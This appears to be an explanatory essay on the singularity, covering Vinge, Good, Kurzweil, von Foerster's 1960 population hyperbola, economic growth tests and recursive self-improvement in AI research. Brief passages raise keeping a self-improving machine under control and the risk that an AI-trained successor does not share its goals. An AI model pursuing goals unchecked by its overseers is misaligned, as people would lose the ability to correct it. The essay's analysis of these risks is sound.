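Vinge called the improvement of people through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because humans already have the parts that are hardest to design. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. He had also hoped amplification would be safer than AI, but he came to doubt it. It could produce a "rather sinister elite", and a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one shaped by millions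 of years of deadly competition.

Vinge admitted that three of the four routes depend largely on better hardware, which is why he based his date on the hardware trend. All four could also fail together. If people never learned to automate the design of very complex systems, he wrote, hardware would level off, nothing would ever "wake up", and the result would look like a golden age in which progress had ended. In 1998, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff through many small connected devices first among the possibilities. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because software might stay too hard to manage.

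The argument for unpredictability is that to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Vinge added that such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. He thought that ordinary ideas of the self, and even of good and evil, would then no longer apply, because people formed them for separate minds that exchange very little information.

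However, the chess example also shows what is wrong with the strong claim. A weak player can't guess Deep Blue's next move but can be very confident that Deep Blue will win. Knowing the machine's goal and that it plays well is enough to predict the result without predicting the moves. Bostrom made a similar point in the 1998 debate: if people knew a superintelligence's values, they could predict a good deal about the world it would make. Some predictions hold whatever its values are. Sandberg notes that nothing can spread faster than light, so in time t any civilisation can reach a volume of space of at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light.

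Vinge could still reply that a chess player knows the rules and what counts as winning, whereas people might not know what a superintelligence wanted and might misread what they saw. This is a serious worry, but it concerns not knowing the machine's goals, which its makers might be able to do something about. As Bostrom pointed out, if nothing could be foreseen, there would be no point in trying to make the Singularity go well. A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. The futurist website Transpolitica argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond anything we can conceive, and therefore expect profound change, without knowing what those ideas will be.

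Vinge seems to have held something like the weaker version. By 1998 he was saying only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and he admitted to speculating about the world afterwards, usually after acknowledging that he had no grounds to do so. Hanson was disappointed. He concluded that Vinge just meant by "singularity" that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about the timing and speed of those changes were not part of the concept.

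There is little evidence for or against a prediction horizon. Sandberg thinks growth figures can probably neither support nor refute one. He also points out that experts are usually bad at long-range forecasting even without a singularity, so a run of failed forecasts would prove little.

### The intelligence explosion

Good claims that there is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence should lead to more of both. Yudkowsky holds the strong claim, which compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly fewer than one further improvement of similar size, but if the average is slightly more than one, it surges until it meets a physical limit.

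Yudkowsky illustrates the core claim with people who have computer links in their brains and use their improved minds to design the next generation of links. The loop therefore needs intelligence that improves intelligence, but not necessarily AI. Most recent writers do have AI in mind. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, distinguishes an explosion that better software could drive alone from those that would also need AI to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production.

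The loop could also be gradual. According to an answer in an EA Forum thread on how these terms differ, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human researchers may produce jumps in AI ability large enough that self-improvement isn't needed first.

In 2009 this school had an argument for an intelligence explosion, but Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of how one could occur. He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. Modelling an intelligence explosion seemed to require a way to bound the abilities of minds that nobody had seen. The argument also assumes that improvements don't get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which a critic can deny. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities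 Institute, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has successfully defended it.

### Where the schools contradict each other

Kurzweil's timetable extends past his Singularity. In 2001 he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains around 2049, and that one cent would buy it around 2059. That implies the cost falls by a factor of 100,000 in ten years, halving about every seven months. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can know this, because by then minds greater than ours will be making the decisions. If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, the forecast is too slow, because designers who think a million times faster than people would not wait seven months for the next halving. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about anyone who extrapolates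 Moore's law to 2099.

A smooth curve is compatible with an unpredictable future if the curve ends at the point where prediction becomes impossible. Vinge took this approach when he used hardware trends to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive and declined to extend them further. Kurzweil can't, because he wants the curve to continue past that point.

Kurzweil also mixes a gradual merger with a sudden runaway. In his reply to Kevin Kelly, the singularity is "not a discrete event", and growth through it is smooth. But his 2001 essay also imagines scientists who improve their own minds until they are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and make a century of progress in an hour. This is Good's intelligence explosion with enhanced people in place of machines. In a magazine article, Kurzweil put the "merger of man and machine" and "the sudden explosion in machine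 intelligence" into one sentence. If people and machines improve together over decades, people have time to adjust and may stay in charge, but in a runaway that takes days or months, most people would be left behind before they could join in.

Other popularisers blend the schools. The Technium, Kelly's online book in progress, presents Vinge's idea as a sequence in which computer power grows exponentially, computers design smarter computers, and a line on a graph heads for infinity. These steps don't follow from one another, because exponential growth never reaches infinity and cheaper chips don't guarantee a machine that can design its successor. Sandberg adds that the past growth data people use to estimate a singularity probably can't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. A reader convinced by Kurzweil's graph of 49 machines therefore has good evidence that computing became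 cheaper very quickly, but still has to judge the other two claims on their own arguments.

| School and best-known holder | What it expects | Does it need self-improving AI? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology speeds up along smooth curves, which allow dated forecasts. People gradually merge with their machines. | No. People with ever better tools can drive most of the curve. | A long stall in which one technology levels off and no other takes over |
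| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than ours make the future strange or, in the strong version, impossible to predict. | No. Enhanced people or networks would be enough. | Detailed forecasts that keep coming true after such minds are at work |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligent systems design better ones in a runaway that only physical limits stop. | Usually. People who improve their own brains could also form the loop. | Smarter systems that find each further gain harder, so that progress doesn't speed up |

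## What would a singularity look like in growth figures?

A growth curve contains a singularity only if it reaches infinity at a definite date. The exponential curve, which popular accounts show most often, never does. In exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes equally long:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the starting amount and T is a fixed number of years that sets the growth rate. The formula gives a finite value for every date. No date stands out, because exponential growth looks the same from every moment, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The sharp bend in an exponential graph depends on the scale, so redrawing the graph to end fifty years later moves the bend. Kurzweil's curves climb faster than an exponential, but they also have a finite value at every date.

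Hyperbolic growth does have a singular date, tₛ:

N(t) = C / (tₛ − t)

This is the function 1/x again, with a constant, C, in place of 1 and the time remaining in place of x. The yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is about 1 percent with a century to go and 10 percent with a decade to go. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. With a century to go, the doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, which adds up to 100.

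The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 in year 0 and take 50 years to double for the first time. The hyperbolic one reaches its singularity in year 100.

| Doubling | Exponential: time taken | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: time taken | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 years | 50 | 50 years | 50 |
| 2nd | 50 years | 100 | 25 years | 75 |
| 3rd | 50 years | 150 | 12.5 years | 87.5 |
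| 4th | 50 years | 200 | 6.25 years | 93.75 |
| 10th | 50 years | 500 | about 36 days | 99.9 |

In year 100 the exponential quantity has reached 4, and the hyperbolic one has no value. But for the first fifty years the exponential quantity is slightly larger, so someone with only a short run of early data could easily mistake one curve for the other.

### Infinity on a Friday

The most famous hyperbola of this kind describes human population. In their *Science* paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

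Biologists usually expect crowding to bend an animal population's growth into an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population then lives better and grows faster. In the paper's equation, the growth rate rises with the population, N:

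dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

If k is 1, twice as many people means twice the percentage growth rate, and the solution is a hyperbola. To find the constants, the three fitted the curve to two dozen published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They got 0.990 for k, give or take 0.009, and a singular date of 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The full formula is

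N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

and it typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

In 1960, there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion. The same calculation for later years gives the following figures.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
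| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |
| Late 2026 | No finite value | 8.3 billion |

The paper gives the time to the next doubling as 0.445 of the years remaining, but its formula gives about 0.50. This slip does not affect the date.

The predicted date has passed, but that alone doesn't refute the formula, since the margin of error runs into 2032. The population figures for 2020 do refute it. Even with the latest date in that range and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, far more than the actual population.

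Before that, the equation had done surprisingly well. It gives 4.7 billion for 1987, the year the real population passed 5 billion and Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Demographers had been scathing about the forecast. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who in 1962 expected it to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

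### Why the curve broke

Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The formula depends on a loop in which more people produce more know-how, and more know-how supports more people. The second half of the loop stopped holding because families had fewer children as they became richer and more of their children survived. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

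Population growth would have had to fall below the hyperbolic curve even if families had stayed large. The curve's doubling time shrinks to zero as the singular date approaches, but a human population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Yakovenko suggests that the limit comes much earlier, when the time left before the singular date is about as long as a human life, and in 1960 that date was 67 years away.

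Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes down to zero at the singular date. The points follow a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line reaches zero in 2030. Earlier growth was much slower, and at first close to exponential, so a single trend does not fit the two thousand years covered by the 1960 formula. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the points rise above the line, which means that population grew more slowly than the hyperbola.

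Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall. This is another fitted curve that doesn't explain why people have children, and its forecast may already be wrong. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, above his predicted peak, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations ones. The UN expects a much later and higher peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

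It is also hard to estimate a singular date from the data. Yakovenko describes an earlier analysis of data up to 2000 in which 2030, 2040 and 2050 each gave a workable curve. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve, suggests that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well. So anyone who extrapolates a hyperbola to a particular year is relying on the least certain number in the formula.

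### From a conditional to a prophecy

*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (von Foerster et al., 1960) says in its subtitle that population will approach infinity "if" it keeps growing as before. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, to prevent this. At the time, that would have meant roughly halving the birth rate. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). He thinks its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. Von Foerster, who had trained as a stage magician, never revealed the joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports from his archive that von Foerster and his coauthors first planned to say people would "choke" to death, then changed the word to "squeezed".

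Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) had an alarming headline, but the article said plainly that von Foerster did not really believe people would breed themselves to infinity. Later versions often left out this caveat. LADbible (2025) said he had predicted the end of the world, with the population going from its highest level to "zilch" at a "demographic singularity". Legit.ng's *Scientist Predicts the World Will End in 2026* presented the forecast as if he had just made it, although he died in 2002.

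Even articles meant to correct the story of von Foerster's doomsday forecast have misdescribed its growth curve. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) says he assumed exponential growth, which could not have produced a doomsday because it never reaches infinity at a finite date. A fact-check by SEECheck (2024) also describes the forecast as exponential growth, with the population "doubling every year". At that rate, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have become more than a trillion by 1969.

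### The economists' versions

World output has a similar history. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short online essay, lists how long the economy took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the current one is taking longer still. So the economy seemed to be heading for a singularity until about the time population growth slowed. That timing makes sense if new ideas come from people. If so, machines able to do research could restart the acceleration, since their numbers don't depend on the birth rate.

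The ancient figures are guesses, however. In the discussion in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built a statistical model of such data conceded that the data are so bad that complex mathematics may add little to verbal debate.

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, sees a series of exponentials in the same history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides two million years of estimated output into three "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode follows the pattern, the economy could double in days. Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time have varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put it at between one month and four years, and in 2008 he put it at between a week and a month. Three modes give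 only two transitions, and Hanson wrote that they "weakly" suggest a new one within a century.

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean the jump from one growth mode to the next. Growth stays finite, but the change would be obvious. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus uses a much lower threshold, defining the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). At that rate the economy doubles in a little under four years. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asks whether cheap computing could produce such growth, and finds that this depends on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. If it can replace most of them, the fast-improving part of the economy raises growth overall.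 Otherwise, the inputs that computers don't supply limit growth, however cheap computing becomes.

Nordhaus used this model to derive signs that should appear as a singularity approaches. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* counts six tests. Productivity growth should speed up, for example, but he found it slowing. The share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100 percent, because machines would do nearly all the work. He concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

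Anyone can repeat Nordhaus's tests as new statistics come out. But he published the first version in 2015 and the final one in 2021, before AI systems could do much research or office work, so his results are little guide to how such systems will affect growth. The tests would also give little warning of a sudden takeoff, because the signs and the event might appear in the same year's figures.

In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones returned to the mathematical meaning and distinguished two kinds of growth explosion, which Cunningham also quotes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's curves, with their growing exponents, would be Type I, and von Foerster's hyperbola is Type II. Ordinary exponential growth is neither, because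 its growth rate is constant.

Nobody could observe a complete Type II explosion, since a finite world cannot produce infinite output. At most, statisticians could record output that followed a hyperbola for a while and then fell below it, as population did. In a Type I explosion, output stays finite at all times, but no set of figures could confirm that growth would keep accelerating forever. While either type was under way, the figures would show several doublings in a row, each faster than the last.

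A growth threshold is easier to check. Besides Nordhaus's 20 percent, Cunningham lists one from the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who calls growth above 30 percent a year "explosive." Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use nearly the same figure but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count.

World growth is nowhere near any of these. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, uses a baseline of about 3 percent a year, at which output doubles in about 23 years. By Nordhaus's definition, then, the singularity that Altman announced in July 2026 had not begun. Davidson's summary of the report says growth has been roughly constant since 1900, but he argues that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration, given how much growth sped up before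 1900.

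## How does recursive self-improvement differ from a singularity?

Growth figures can show that change has sped up, but not why. Recursive self-improvement is one possible cause of faster change, and a singularity is one possible result. People often treat the two as one idea, partly because I. J. Good went from one to the other in a single sentence in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then has five steps:

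1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, which leads to an intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good's conclusion depends on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but people who quote him often leave out this condition.

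By definition, the machine is a better designer than any individual, but large teams design modern chips and AI models. The machine could do each team member's job better than that person and still get less done than the whole team, at least until someone could afford to run thousands of copies of it.

It also isn't obvious why the new machine should be better than its own designer, and not just better than anything people could make. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then human designers can reach that level of intelligence. The machine is a better designer than people are, so it can go beyond that level and make something more intelligent than itself.

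The biggest gap is between building one better machine and an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it requires a long run of improvements whose gains don't shrink too quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and disagree with it, pointing out that ideas may get harder to find or the process may run short of something it needs.

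### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. In his terms, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues for three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
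2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on an early date. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or machines that don't want to build successors.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should produce it faster. An opponent could reply that the brain is not a machine, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

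Whether human-level AI leads to AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) depends on how people build it. Chalmers notes that sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more exact simulation of a brain is still a simulation of that brain. Machine learning is easier to extend because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and it is the method developers have used since Chalmers wrote.

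The step from AI+ to AI++ is the most disputed. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original machine. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original.

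"Ten percent more intelligent" has no fixed meaning without a scale. Chalmers admits that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails, so he asks for one that fits the ordinary sense of "intelligent". The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, noting that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research on chess, Go and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

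Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis may even understate the returns to ability, since a 10 percent gain in ability could bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. He writes that a relatively small difference in ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Both objections are fair. At most, the example shows that returns were high once, but an explosion requires them to stay high for many generations.

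Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence" and starts instead with any ability that amplifies itself. Programming might be one, since a better programmer can write a program that is better at programming. But an explosion in programming ability matters to most people only if other abilities rise with it, such as the ability to do science or make peace, and only if someone uses them. Chalmers's formula is "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Recursive self-improvement is the first of these three conditions, and a singularity requires all of them. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

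### The loop inside an AI company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, describes how the loop works in practice. Building a leading model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI can take over parts of this work in stages:

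- **Writing code.** Early chatbots wrote short snippets, which people copied into their own files. Later systems could edit whole files, run the code themselves and pass work to other AI systems.
- **Running experiments.** In one regular test, Anthropic gives its model Claude a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program faster. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again.
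- **Proposing ideas.** Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came up with hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.
- **Training a successor.** The company puts the improvements into its next model and sets that model to the same work.

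For the loop to continue, the successor has to be better at AI research, not just at the tests the public uses to compare models. In June 2026, people at Anthropic were still better than Claude at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Favaro and Clark doubt that this gap will hold the loop back for long. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

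The "self" in "self-improvement" can mislead. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and train a new model from scratch, from a "hard" kind, in which a model changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. AI companies are working towards the easy kind. According to the post, the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks. The difference also matters for safety, because a model that trains a successor has no guarantee that the successor will share its goals.

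The hard kind is closer to a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. His Gödel Machine would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists more recent systems and classes most of them as "bounded". One of them keeps improving a training script to get a better score on a single measure. Such a loop can run without human help, but it can't improve much further once the script is about as good as it can be.

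### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and found that researchers used the same terms for very different ambitions. The survey sorted the work by what the system improves, from its own answers to the research process itself, and by how much people remain involved.

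METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on the same confusion. Everyone they discuss uses the term for feedback from the abilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models, but in three different ways:

- Some people mean any feedback at all.
- Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.
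- Others mean that AI develops its successors with full autonomy.

As Cunningham and colleagues note, the weakest meaning would cover almost any technology, so Crowcroft's toolmaking would count. The two stronger meanings are independent. Each advance could come sooner than the last at a company where people still chose every research direction, and machines could do all the research at another company while each advance took longer than the one before.

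Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s while writing about a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite itself. Cunningham's June 2026 survey of definitions found that writers have coined many related terms since Good's paper, and that most never caught on with anyone else. Some are very specific. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, for example, describe AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

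Clark separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. People can easily shift from one meaning to the other. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that was helping to speed up AI research, something Anthropic reported early signs of. A month later, Favaro and Clark used the same term for full autonomy and wrote, "We are not there yet."

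The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by asking what would happen to a field if someone removed either the people or the AI. At "adequacy", AI can keep the field going without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would become more productive if the people left. A chess player who defers to a computer on every move is at or near supremacy, because the player contributes nothing, however well the pair plays. Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. A company could therefore reach supremacy in research while still needing people to make its chips.

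Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and write instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI is enough to speed up progress in AI without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips. They distinguish this from automation, because machines could do all the work of human researchers without progress accelerating. They also distinguish it from an "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase, which they define much more strictly than he did, as AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time.

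### What can slow the loop

AI companies need chips to run the models that do research, to test new ideas, and to train the finished product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs took only about 10 percent. Extra AI researchers can't contribute much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

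Better algorithms may also need more chips before they pay off, because some of them help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T. After that, C stays at T² until the company gets more chips.

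Data can also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is actually progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering can probably produce big gains only once. AI could contribute more by helping to design the exercises that models practise on later in training.

Another obstacle to runaway improvement is that training a model from scratch takes months, however quickly its designers think. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that a runaway is possible despite this delay and the cost of experiments, partly because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. The delays might therefore shrink as the software improves.

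The work people still do can also slow recursive self-improvement. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

The most general obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish in shallow water are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who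 works on them.

He is probably right about that, but harder ideas don't always mean slower progress. Chips kept improving throughout those years because companies put far more people and money into the work. AI might increase research effort much faster than companies can hire. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on whether the effort or the difficulty grows faster.

### A simple model

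A short formula makes the contest precise. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much an AI system can do on a fixed set of chips, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of S = c × R^a / S^b

The constant c scales the growth rate. The exponent a measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

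While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose AI does all of it, and that research effort rises in step with the quality of the software. R is then proportional to S, and the formula becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If a is smaller than b, each improvement takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

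Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If a − b is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before (1/√2). If a − b is −0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long.

| Doubling | a − b = 0.5 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 4 years |
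| 10th | about 16 days | 12 months | about 23 years |
| Time for all ten | about 40 months | 10 years | about 75 years |

The accelerating loop improves the software a thousandfold in about 40 months. Its growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months because the doubling times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.71) months. The slowing loop needs about 75 years for the same thousandfold gain. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone doesn't determine whether there will be an explosion.

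In 1996, Yudkowsky made an argument, quoted by Chalmers, that matches the case where a − b is 1. In his argument, computers double in speed with every two years of work, and once AI does the work, each doubling in speed halves the time the work takes. Successive doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed reaches infinity after four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it could happen without any machine becoming more intelligent.

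Real limits would stop any of these curves well short of infinity. By the tenth doubling in the accelerating case, a company would have to find, test and build in an improvement every 16 days, but training a model from scratch now takes months. Some parts of the software can also improve only so much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no improvement can more than double its efficiency. They also consider the case where AI is good at improving only one part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the computing and AI cuts the computing for one of them to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. This would produce a growth spurt that ends unless AI also learns to improve the other step.

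A sudden jump in speed also differs from acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research from whether the pace then rises or falls. Research might suddenly go ten times as fast and then gradually slow down. Observers would notice the jump long before they could tell whether the pace was rising or falling.

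### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can't observe a and b directly, but they can infer the ratio between them from years of steady progress. If software improves at a constant rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. So a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson looked at how much AI algorithms have improved with research effort and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

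Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful because they count the chips used for experiments as part of research effort. In one of their calculations, these chips account for about two-thirds of the effort and labour for the rest. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour raises total effort by only 26 percent. The returns then fall below 1, to about a third of what they would otherwise be, so the loop would slow down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that AI will expand each leading company's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, a hundred times the labour would give less than five times the research effort.

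They disagree with Eth and Davidson mainly about whether clever AI can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's group, which describes the paper's findings as inconclusive.

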